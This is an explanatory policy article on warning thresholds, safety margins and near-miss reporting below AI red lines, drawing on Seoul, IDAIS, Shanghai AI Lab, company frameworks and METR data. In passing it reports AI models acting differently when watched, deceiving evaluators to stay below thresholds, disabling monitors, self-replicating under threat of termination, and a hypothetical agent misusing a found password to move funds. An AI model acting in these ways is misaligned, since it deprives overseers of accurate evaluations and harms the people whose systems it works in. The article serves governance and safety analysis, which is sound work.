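# Warning thresholds, safety margins and near-miss reporting below AI red lines

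## What a warning threshold is and where the idea entered AI policy

An AI red line is an absolute limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may build or do with them. A warning threshold is a measurable level below that line. A developer whose system reaches the threshold has broken no rule but takes on duties, such as running further tests, telling a regulator or waiting for approval before continuing. The safety margin is the distance between the warning threshold and the red line, expressed in time or in the units the threshold uses. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm or a breach of the red line but did not, whether because of a safeguard, human intervention or luck.

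The terminology is not yet settled. Some frameworks speak of yellow lines, alert thresholds or early-warning levels, and the larger AI companies have their own capability levels that serve part of the same purpose. Such arrangements are long established in nuclear safeguards, aviation and fisheries but recent in AI policy. Thresholds of some kind were in use there by 2023, and in 2024 companies, governments and groups of scientists took up the subject internationally within a few months of each other.

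### An example

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The wording is in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), held in AGORA, a public archive of AI governance documents.

Suppose a government wrote that line into law, with numbers invented here for illustration. Its evaluators might divide an attack on a company into ten steps, from finding a way in to moving money out, and test each new model on a closed practice network. A model that completes all ten steps without help is over the red line. The government sets the warning threshold at six steps, which leaves a margin of four. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must report the result and repeat the test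 every month.

Suppose another model, which never managed more than three steps in testing, is doing routine work inside a customer's systems. It finds a password that somebody left in a file and begins transferring funds, but a bank clerk notices and blocks the payment. No money is lost, and the model's test results are well below the warning threshold. The event is still a near-miss because it came close to the harm that the red line is there to prevent.

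### Why a design needs both

A warning threshold suits a danger that grows gradually. If each new model manages one more step than the last, the regulator can see the danger approaching and act in time. But the regulator depends entirely on the test, which can give too low a reading for several reasons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, pointed out that models in real use often work alongside other models, so evaluators who test them one at a time may understate the risk. A model may also behave differently when it is under observation. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), experts at the Athens Roundtable, a policy conference that met in London in December 2025, listed this among the risks of losing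 control of AI and regarded it as something researchers had already seen in advanced systems. Evaluators can also miss a danger because nobody thought to test for it, as with the password in the example.

Near-miss reports can give regulators information from outside testing. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, argued that incidents and near-misses can show when the risk of crossing a particular red line is growing, and can also expose harms for which nobody has yet drawn a line. It reasoned that general-purpose systems have too many possible uses for anyone to list every unacceptable outcome in advance.

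These reports are also limited because they exist only after something has gone wrong, and only if someone noticed and was willing to say so. A regulator who relied on them alone would learn of some dangers only after a close call. A dangerous ability that no one has yet used produces no near-misses, and a year without reports may mean either that the systems are safe or that nobody is looking.

Test results and near-miss reports can be used to check each other. If a model well below the warning threshold causes a near-miss, the threshold may be too high or the test may measure the wrong thing. If a model crosses the threshold, the regulator has reason to look more closely at how it behaves in use, even if nothing has happened yet.

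### The Seoul texts of May 2024

Some AI thresholds already existed by 2024. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, identified high-risk models by the amount of computation used to train them, as Raman and colleagues noted, and OpenAI published a framework with its own thresholds the same year. The AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea hosted jointly, was new in that companies and governments from many countries took up the subject together. On 21 May 2024 the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI in France, Samsung and Naver in Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that more organisations had joined by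 February 2025.

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, that set out the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and describe what it would do if a model met or exceeded a threshold. It could develop and deploy further only if it judged that the risk remaining after its safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, it was not to develop or deploy the model at all.

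An intolerable-risk threshold in this sense differs slightly from a red line because the words about mitigation make it conditional. A model that could teach someone to make a nerve agent may still be acceptable if the company's filters reliably stop it from doing so. Whether that condition is safe depends on how good the filters are. Raman and colleagues wrote that users can get round virtually all existing guardrails with trick prompts, or remove them by further training, and concluded that some thresholds should ignore mitigations. That was a judgement about the safeguards of early 2025, and better ones would weaken it. An outright prohibition does not depend on how good the safeguards are.

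One clause in the commitments comes close to the idea of a warning. Companies must assess whether a model has breached a threshold, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". This requires some measure of distance, which a warning threshold also needs. But a company that finds its model just short of the threshold may carry on as before, and the commitments set no particular point at which it must tell anyone. Companies promise in general terms to be transparent and to share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". They may withhold from the public anything whose disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

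The text also contains no number, margin or common warning level. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or a mix of these. Two companies could therefore both meet their commitments with thresholds that outsiders could not compare.

A day later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union said they planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks from advanced models would be severe without appropriate mitigation. They gave two examples of abilities that could pose such risks: helping non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by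 deception or by replicating without permission. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China took part in the discussions, but it is not listed as a signatory.

The companies used the word "intolerable" for their thresholds, while the ministers used "severe". The ministers never linked the two and attached no consequence to theirs, though one could read their thresholds as a lower level, at which governments start to pay attention before risks become intolerable. Raman and colleagues noted that in January 2025, shortly before the French summit, The Future Society and its partners were still asking the participants for concrete thresholds to supplement what the companies had promised.

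Raman and colleagues recommended setting a "critical" level distinctly below the intolerable one. A model would reach it when it brought a substantial increase in capability or risk, not just a detectable one. If a company draws its red line for weapons knowledge at the level of a human expert, they suggested stopping well short of that, perhaps halfway, especially for models whose weights the company plans to publish, since it cannot recall them afterward. They gave no derivation for "halfway", but they defended acting on rough figures, arguing that good data would be scarce and that "good, not perfect" thresholds were better than none.

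### The scientists' call for earlier triggers

The clearest early request for warning thresholds came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The cyberattack red line in the example above comes from the Beijing meeting of 10 and 11 March 2024, two months before Seoul. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They also proposed ruling out systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase their own power, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.

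Their remaining red line, on deception, protects all the others. They wrote that no system should be able to make its designers or regulators consistently misjudge how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. This matters more for a warning system than any single danger, because a model that could do this could also keep its test results below the warning threshold.

The Beijing scientists asked for one duty that begins before a red line. Governments should register models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds" (compute is the amount of calculation used in training). Registration would show a government which models to watch, but not how close any of them was to a prohibited ability. According to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm for the proposals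 on the second day. No government signed them.

The group went further in Venice on 6 to 8 September 2024, when it called for early-warning thresholds. The scientists defined these as capability levels at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing" a red line. Gardels printed the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A model below the early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer should submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the design is unlikely to cause harm. The state could require independent experts to approve that case before any further training or deployment.

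This is a warning threshold in the full sense, because it sets a level below the line and a duty that starts there. The words "may cross" also allow for the test being wrong. The scientists did not specify a test or how far below the line the level should be. Their recommendations also include incident reporting, central databases of AI incidents, contingency plans, "tripwires" and an international body to bring national safety authorities together. According to the organisers' summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the purpose of the meeting was to find ways to enforce the Beijing lines. The newsletter aisafetychina reported in *Special Edition* that a further dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025 again called for red lines.

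### The Global Call and its deadline

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a coalition of civil society groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage. Its signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them operational by then, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". By July 2026 the organisers counted more than 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award.

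The campaign endorses no particular list of red lines, but its examples show where warning thresholds can help. Some concern what a system can do, such as replicating itself or out-persuading human experts, and evaluators can hope to see a model approach these gradually. Others concern how people use a system, such as a government letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Test scores cannot show how close a government is to doing that. For prohibitions on use, a designer has to rely on advance notice and reports of near misses.

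In a discussion of loss of control at the Athens Roundtable, some experts wanted specific capability milestones to trigger stricter limits automatically. Others replied that self-improvement is continuous and has already begun, so any threshold will be arbitrary and open to political attack. The objection has force against a red line, where an arbitrary number decides whether a product is legal. It has less force against a warning threshold, because a developer who crosses a badly chosen one has to do more testing and reporting but has not broken the law.

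As of late November 2026, governments do not appear close to what the Call asked for, though the idea still has support. In September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for agreed international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 9 November President Macron of France announced the Paris Call for AI Security, whose supporters back independent evaluations and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *Internationale Sicherheit der KI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor sanctions.

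Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", which would mean late 2027. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports a more modest request, that states "begin discussions". A risk management framework need not prohibit anything, so he was asking for something other than red lines, although he did repeat his support for a ban on autonomous weapons. The framework he had in mind, as described in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), included comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, all of which a warning system would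 need.

The Call's organisers had also described a smaller goal for 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement by willing states launching them. Something of that kind remains possible, since the G20 leaders are due to meet in mid-December. An agreement with working enforcement by 31 December does not look realistic.

### Four design questions

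Whoever writes the eventual rules will have to settle four questions that Seoul, Venice and the Global Call left open. The first is what the threshold should measure, since the companies may each choose a different basis. The second is how much margin to leave between the warning and the red line, for which the only proposed figure is "halfway". The third is what a developer must do at each level, beyond the safety case that the Venice scientists wanted. The fourth is who must be told when a model crosses a threshold or a near miss occurs. This could be the developer's own board, its regulator, the public, or a rival government such as Washington or Beijing, through a channel that both sides trust.

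## Choosing what the warning threshold measures

A regulator can base a warning on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, what the model can do in tests, an estimate of the harm it may cause, or how it behaves. The measures available earliest tend to be the poorest guides to the danger. A developer knows the size of a training run before it begins, but can predict little from it about what the model will be able to do. A risk estimate addresses the danger directly, but nobody can yet make one reliably.

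*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares thresholds based on compute, capability and risk. It recommends that regulators use compute to identify models that need a closer look, and capability tests to decide when extra safety measures must begin. Risk estimates would help set the capability thresholds but would not settle any decision alone. This approach still looks sensible, mainly because the difficulties the paper describes in estimating risk remain. The paper does not treat behaviour as a separate measure, though some of the gravest red lines, such as those on deception and self-copying, concern behaviour.

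### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The 2023 US executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ and required companies to notify the government before developing such a model. Training compute can warn earlier than any other measure because developers can estimate it before the model exists. It is also the easiest to measure exactly, because developers can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

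But compute is only an indirect measure of potential harm. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage, but neither link is firm. A developer with better methods gets a more capable model from the same compute. Further training after the main run, or new tools for the model to use, can add abilities with little extra compute. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommended that developers retest a model whenever they materially change its training data, later training, architecture, tools or manner of release. A threshold that counts only computing operations could miss all of these changes.

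In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, proposed an international agreement that would use compute for the red line as well. Countries would ban training above a set amount of compute and monitor training runs in a band below it. The warning threshold and the red line would be in the same unit, so anyone could see the margin between them. Developers also choose how much compute to use, so they could not cross the red line unexpectedly, as they might if it were defined by a capability that can emerge during training.

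Koessler and colleagues advised against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because they thought it too crude. A compute ban uses it this way, and would stop some harmless large models while allowing some dangerous small ones. As training methods improve, a run inside the monitored band might also produce a model that once required a banned run, so the countries would have to keep lowering both limits. The best case for compute bands is that governments that doubt each other's tests, or doubt that any test would catch a dangerous model in time, may accept a crude limit because they can check it.

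### Tested capability

Companies have relied mostly on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) traces their safety frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), nearly all published frameworks now set triggers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and for cyberattacks.

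A capability test gives a later warning than compute because evaluators need a model to test, but they can run it during training and before release. It also measures something closer to the harm, though its precision depends on whether a good test exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, the harm must be new compared with what people could do with older tools, and evaluators must have a test that closely tracks the potential for harm. The last condition is reasonable for a threshold, but it can keep a danger off the list if nobody knows how to test for it.

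*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) uses a workshop with 22 experts to identify faults in such tests. The participants worried that developers may tune models to the test, that models may notice when they are being tested, and that companies report results in ways nobody can compare. They agreed that evaluators should build tests around particular risk scenarios instead of using general tests. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, company policies share an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

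The workshop also raised saturation, which matters most for a warning. Once nearly every strong model scores close to the maximum, a test can no longer show that one of them is nearer to danger than another. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an example of two models with similar scores on a knowledge test but very different scores on practical tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 academic and professional subjects, DeepSeek-V3 scored 83.3 and OpenAI's o4-mini 81.5. On GAIA, a set of practical tasks that may require browsing the web and running code, DeepSeek-V3 scored 20.0 and o4-mini 61.2, about three times as high.

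*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes the same pattern for dangerous abilities. Knowledge of hazardous subjects has largely levelled off among the leading models, but the ability to act autonomously still separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a warning threshold written today, a test of whether a model can carry out a task is therefore better than a test of whether it can answer questions about it.

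A threshold also needs a fixed scale. To rank its 18 models, Shanghai AI Lab converted each score to a number between 0 and 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

On GAIA the lowest score was 4.9 and the highest 61.2, so DeepSeek-R1, with 50.3, gets 45.4 / 56.3, or 0.81. If a new model then scored 90, DeepSeek-R1 would drop to 45.4 / 85.1, or 0.53, without having changed. The formula works for ranking models, but if a regulator set the warning threshold at 0.8, older models would fall back below it each time a better one came out.

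### Estimated risk

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. Under US aviation rules, for instance, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries that use two such limits, an operator whose risk lies between them must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The lower limit works much like a warning threshold, since crossing it creates a duty to reduce the risk rather than a ban.

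Koessler and colleagues saw advantages in applying this to AI. Regulators could express the danger from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and be equally strict about both. A company that had set its limit in advance would also find it harder to decide later that the risk it faced was acceptable.

Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks each year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $5 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $15 million, of which $10 million is due to the model. But experts who have never seen criminals use the model might put the new rate anywhere between 1.5% and 10%. The model would then add between $2.5 million and $45 million a year, so the experts could not tell whether it had crossed a $20 million threshold.

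Real estimates have more parts than this, and the parts affect each other. A more capable model may attract more attackers as well as help each of them. Jackson and colleagues noted that a calculation with five quantities has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current calculations treat the quantities as independent, which the group thought was rarely justified. Records of past incidents help little because they often omit whether AI was involved, and estimates of the damage differ between sources.

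Even a reliable estimate would need a limit to compare it with. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, a British body that oversees the transport of dangerous substances accepted a yearly chance of one in a million for an accident that kills 1,000 people, while a Swiss body responsible for tunnels and fixed installations accepted one in 100 billion. A threshold also needs a baseline for any harm that people could already cause without the model. If each company counts only what its model adds to its rivals' products, they may all justify taking risks on the ground that the others are about to.

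For all these reasons, Koessler and colleagues proposed using risk estimates indirectly. A company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, maps the ways a model could lead to the harm, and works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the threshold that evaluators test for. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly turns a tolerated level of risk into measurable indicators, each with its own threshold. The estimate may be wrong, but others can inspect the reasoning behind it, which they can't do when a threshold is phrased as "meaningful uplift" with no account of how much help counts as meaningful.

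### Observed behaviour

A capability test can show that a model could copy itself to another computer, while a behavioural test shows whether it does so when it gets the chance. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* treats loss of control as requiring three things at once: a motive at odds with what people intended, an ability that could do harm, and evasion of monitoring. A capability threshold covers only the ability. Most of the leading systems in that research readily recognised that someone was monitoring them, but only some interfered with the monitor, so a test of awareness alone would barely have distinguished between them.

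Evaluators can test a model's behaviour in staged situations before release, which gives a warning about as early as a capability test does. Evidence from real use comes later and has the same weaknesses as near-miss reports. If the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy where the developer can't see it. Behaviour is also hard to measure exactly. Evaluators can count how often a model lies in a hundred staged situations, but the figure depends on which situations they thought of.

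Because of those limits, behaviour is a weak trigger on its own, but it is valuable alongside capability. If a model scores below the warning threshold on every capability test but disables a monitor in a trial, people should act without waiting for a higher score.

### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework in 2025 that has an explicit warning threshold, which they call a yellow line. They issued version 2.0 in July 2026. The method starts from an unacceptable outcome, which is the red line, and works backwards through the conditions that could bring it about:

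- The deployment environment is the setting in which the model works, including the people who use it, the systems it can reach and the oversight it is under.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It may be a criminal, an operator's mistake or the model itself.
- The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. Evaluators look hardest for abilities without which the plan would fail.

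A yellow line is a concrete threat scenario, built from these three, that could contribute to the red-line outcome. For cyberattacks, the evaluators described settings ranging from hidden criminal servers to a network of more than 50 hijacked machines to a state team working from computers cut off from the internet. One of their experiments covered a moderately skilled attacker who uses an AI agent to exploit known weaknesses. They gave each model a closed practice system with standard hacking tools and internet access, and asked it to break into servers and find a hidden piece of text.

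The Shanghai method is a capability test that uses the scenario from a risk estimate, so its threshold includes the attacker and the setting. This answers an objection in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that existing thresholds set out what developers should do as capability rises but have little to do with who may obtain that capability.

The result places a model in one of three zones. Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adapted these zones in November 2026 for models with published weights.

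| Zone | What the general framework permits | What the version for published weights permits |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, with documentation and monitoring through feedback |
| Yellow | Controlled deployment with stronger safeguards | Staged release, access for vetted users, or use through a hosted service while the developer evaluates release of the weights |
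| Red | No further development or deployment, or neither, until the risk comes down | No release; if the weights are already public, the wider network of platforms and users must respond |

### What the tests found

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research and development. Most models were green for self-replication and deception, but several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion and manipulation.

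For biology and chemistry, the evaluators could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said they would need a more detailed study of the threats to claim more. A binary threshold does not allow for this third kind of result, so a regulator has to decide beforehand whether an inconclusive test counts as a crossing. The evaluators did not assign a zone for collusion between AI agents, because they could not judge that danger from capability alone.

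The scores also showed a change that the zones did not. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion, although every model was still green for cyberattacks. Publishing the score along with the zone lets outsiders see safety decline before a model crosses the warning threshold.

Version 1.5 of the test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. It evaluates 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and updates five of the seven risk areas. It does not update the biology and chemistry area, where the earlier result had been inconclusive, or the collusion area. The project's web page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, calls the version an incremental update.

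The tests changed most in difficulty. Liu and colleagues added 17 complex cyberattack scenarios, tested whether a model would copy itself when threatened with termination, and looked at whether agents pick up unsafe habits as they build up their own memory and tools. They also found that a model could become dishonest across many subjects when only 1 to 5% of its training data was faulty. In the hacking exercises, models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake.

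That last finding covers models available by January 2026, and it soon became outdated as a guide to the leading ones. In August, a headline in the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that risk indices on Concordia AI's separate risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. When models change that fast, evaluators need to retest them against a warning threshold often and to date any finding that none has crossed it.

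### Which version of the model to test

Tse and colleagues argued that, for models with published weights, testing the model as released measures the wrong thing. The maker of a hosted model can filter requests and block users, but can do neither once the weights are public. The only remaining safeguard is the model's own training, and some attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ordinary users do not need the skill to do this themselves, because a more expert group can do it once and share the result.

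They therefore wanted evaluators to retrain the model for harmful purposes, as a well-equipped adversary would, and compare the retrained version with the threshold. A model with published weights would reach a given threshold at a lower tested capability than a hosted one. They did not specify how much lower, though a regulator would need that figure most.

Tse and colleagues also consider a fourth factor, society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from harm. On their account, a model crosses the threshold when the setting, the possible attackers and the model's abilities together create more danger than society can absorb. This matches how harm happens, since a model that can help design a virus is less dangerous where every DNA supplier screens its orders. But they relied on an overall judgement, with no formula, and the threshold would vary with each country's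 defences. Two governments could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed it. Each would also have a motive to overrate its own defences when the model came from a domestic company it favoured. For a warning that several states share, it would be safer to fix the capability level and let resilience influence how each state responds.

### The levels in company frameworks

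*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic say about cyberattacks. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's only level describes roughly the same harm as High, a meaningful increase in someone's ability to attack defended targets on a large scale. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy postponed the decision, and version 3.0 dropped the category. The company still tests for these abilities, but the policy doesn't commit it to act on the results.

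The two similar-looking thresholds also measure different things. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's on how much additional harm to expect. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold while an equally capable one stayed below Google DeepMind's, perhaps because Google DeepMind judged that few attackers would get access to it.

High is still a limit in its own right, not a warning threshold in the sense of the opening section. A model at High can already help with serious attacks, so the safeguards at that level are needed whether or not a Critical model ever appears. Reaching High gives some notice of Critical but doesn't show how far away it is.

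The same goes for Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Known weapons are dangerous enough to justify a limit of their own. CB-1 may also be a poor predictor of how close a model is to CB-2, since following an established method and inventing a new one take different abilities.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come closer to a true warning. The company calls its main levels critical capability levels, and an alert threshold is a test result below one of them that signals that a model may be getting close. METR's *pre frontier safety framework*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced, has a similar structure. It has the company start with cheap, general tests, and it places "pre-hazard" thresholds below the thresholds for hazardous abilities. In both designs, a model can cross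 the lower level before it can do the harm. The simplest way to tell a warning level from a dangerous one is to check whether a model that reaches it could already do the harm, and a regulator who adopts a company's levels should check each of them this way. If a model at the lower level is already dangerous, the regulator still needs a warning threshold beneath it.

### A line that most models have crossed

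In the Shanghai persuasion results, most models were over the yellow line in July 2025, so the line is now largely useless as an alarm about a particular model. A regulator who hears that one more model is yellow for persuasion learns almost nothing. The line can still serve to impose duties, because a yellow model is supposed to have stronger safeguards and a controlled deployment, and these are still useful when many models need them.

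The warning line can no longer show whether models are getting closer to the red line. Liu and colleagues found that the newer reasoning models were considerably better at persuasion than earlier generations, but most of these models would already have counted as yellow. They also trained models to resist manipulation, which cut the measured shift in opinion by up to 62%. Both changes show up in the underlying scores but not in the zone labels. A second warning threshold, higher up the same scale, would use that information.

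The line may also have been in the wrong place from the start. The 2025 tests counted a significant shift of opinion in a conversation as a sign of successful persuasion and manipulation, but honest arguments, salespeople and political canvassers also shift opinions. The red line concerns large-scale manipulation, which also requires deceit or unfair pressure, and reach. A test that measured these directly would probably have left more models green in 2025 and provided more information about the others. Some of the testing used another model as the person to be persuaded, and it is uncertain how well such results apply to people.

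Replacing a poor measure is different from raising a threshold because too many models exceed it. Tse and colleagues allow that thresholds for published weights might move upwards as outside researchers find and repair weaknesses. Evidence that the repairs work would justify such a move. Without that evidence, a developer could escape a warning by waiting until its competitors had crossed the threshold too. It is safer to keep the old threshold and its duties in force while evaluators add a better one, and to retire the old one only when they can show that models above it do not bring the harm closer.

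## Calculating how far below the red line to set the warning

A regulator who has chosen a measure and a red line can calculate the warning threshold from four things that evaluators and developers know at least roughly: how fast the measured ability grows, how often they test it, how long people need to respond, and how far off a test result may be.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts in autumn 2024 whether they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. The 166 participants generally wanted thresholds to be justified and to account for uncertainty, but they did not agree on how to justify them. A calculation lets people see which assumption they disagree about, though it will not end the disagreement.

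### Three parts of the margin

The margin has to cover measurement error, growth between tests, and growth while people respond. Suppose a model scores just under the warning threshold. Its true ability may be higher than its score, and the developer keeps improving it until the next scheduled test. The evaluators then need time to produce a result. If the model is now over the threshold, the developer and the regulator need more time to build safeguards, secure the model's weights or agree to stop, and its ability may keep growing during that time. The margin is wide enough if the model is still below the red line when they finish.

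Some AI abilities have grown by roughly the same percentage each month, so it is convenient to count in doublings:

margin = (test interval + time to get results + response time) / doubling time + 1.645 × measurement error + known underestimate

The measurement error is the standard deviation of a test result, also in doublings. At 0.5, a result is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. The multiplier 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve used for random errors, in which a true value lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the measured one only 5% of the time. The last term is for tests that evaluators know are too weak. If better tools would let the model score 50% higher, evaluators add about 0.6 doublings.

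To find the warning threshold, the regulator divides the red line by 2 raised to the power of the margin.

### A worked example

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures length by timing skilled people on each task, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, which the agent usually finishes much faster.

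Suppose a government sets a red line at a time horizon of 40 hours, a figure invented here. Evaluators test every 3 months and need 1 month to produce results, people need 4 months to respond, and the measurement error is 0.5 doublings. The example leaves out any known underestimate. The outcome depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth before a result arrives (4 months) | Growth during the response (4 months) | Allowance for error | Total doublings | Red line divided by | Warning threshold |
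|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1.97 | 3.91 | 10.2 hours |
| 4 months | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 2.82 | 7.07 | 5.7 hours |
| 89 days | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 3.56 | 11.78 | 3.4 hours |

In the middle row, growth accounts for a factor of 4 and measurement error for a factor of 1.8. A warning at 20 hours, half the red line, would leave only one doubling, which would take the model four months at that pace. That is just enough time for the response if the test is perfectly accurate and evaluators catch the model crossing 20 hours on the day it happens.

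### How good the inputs are

In January METR (2026) estimated that its measure of task length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before METR's latest update.

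The 89-day doubling time is probably a little too short. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a modelling mistake. The fix cut the values for recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the estimated growth is slower. Four months is the most reasonable central estimate, but METR's interval for the period since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which would put the warning anywhere between 4.7 and 7.9 hours.

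Overestimating the doubling time is more dangerous than underestimating it. A regulator who assumed seven months would leave a margin of 1.97 doublings. If the true figure were four months, the model would grow by 2 doublings in the eight months before the response was complete, so it would just cross the red line even if the original test had been exact. Nuclear inspectors have an official figure, called conversion time, for how quickly the danger can develop. AI regulators have no comparable figure and would need to re-estimate the doubling time at every round of tests.

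The error of 0.5 doublings is close to what METR's results imply. In January, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range from 170 to 729. If that is a 95% range, the standard deviation is about 0.54 doublings. With METR's previous set of tasks, the range was 110 to 1,268 minutes, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. METR narrowed the range partly by increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the old error, the four-month warning would have been at 3.6 hours instead of 5.7, so better tests can let a developer set the warning much closer to the red line.

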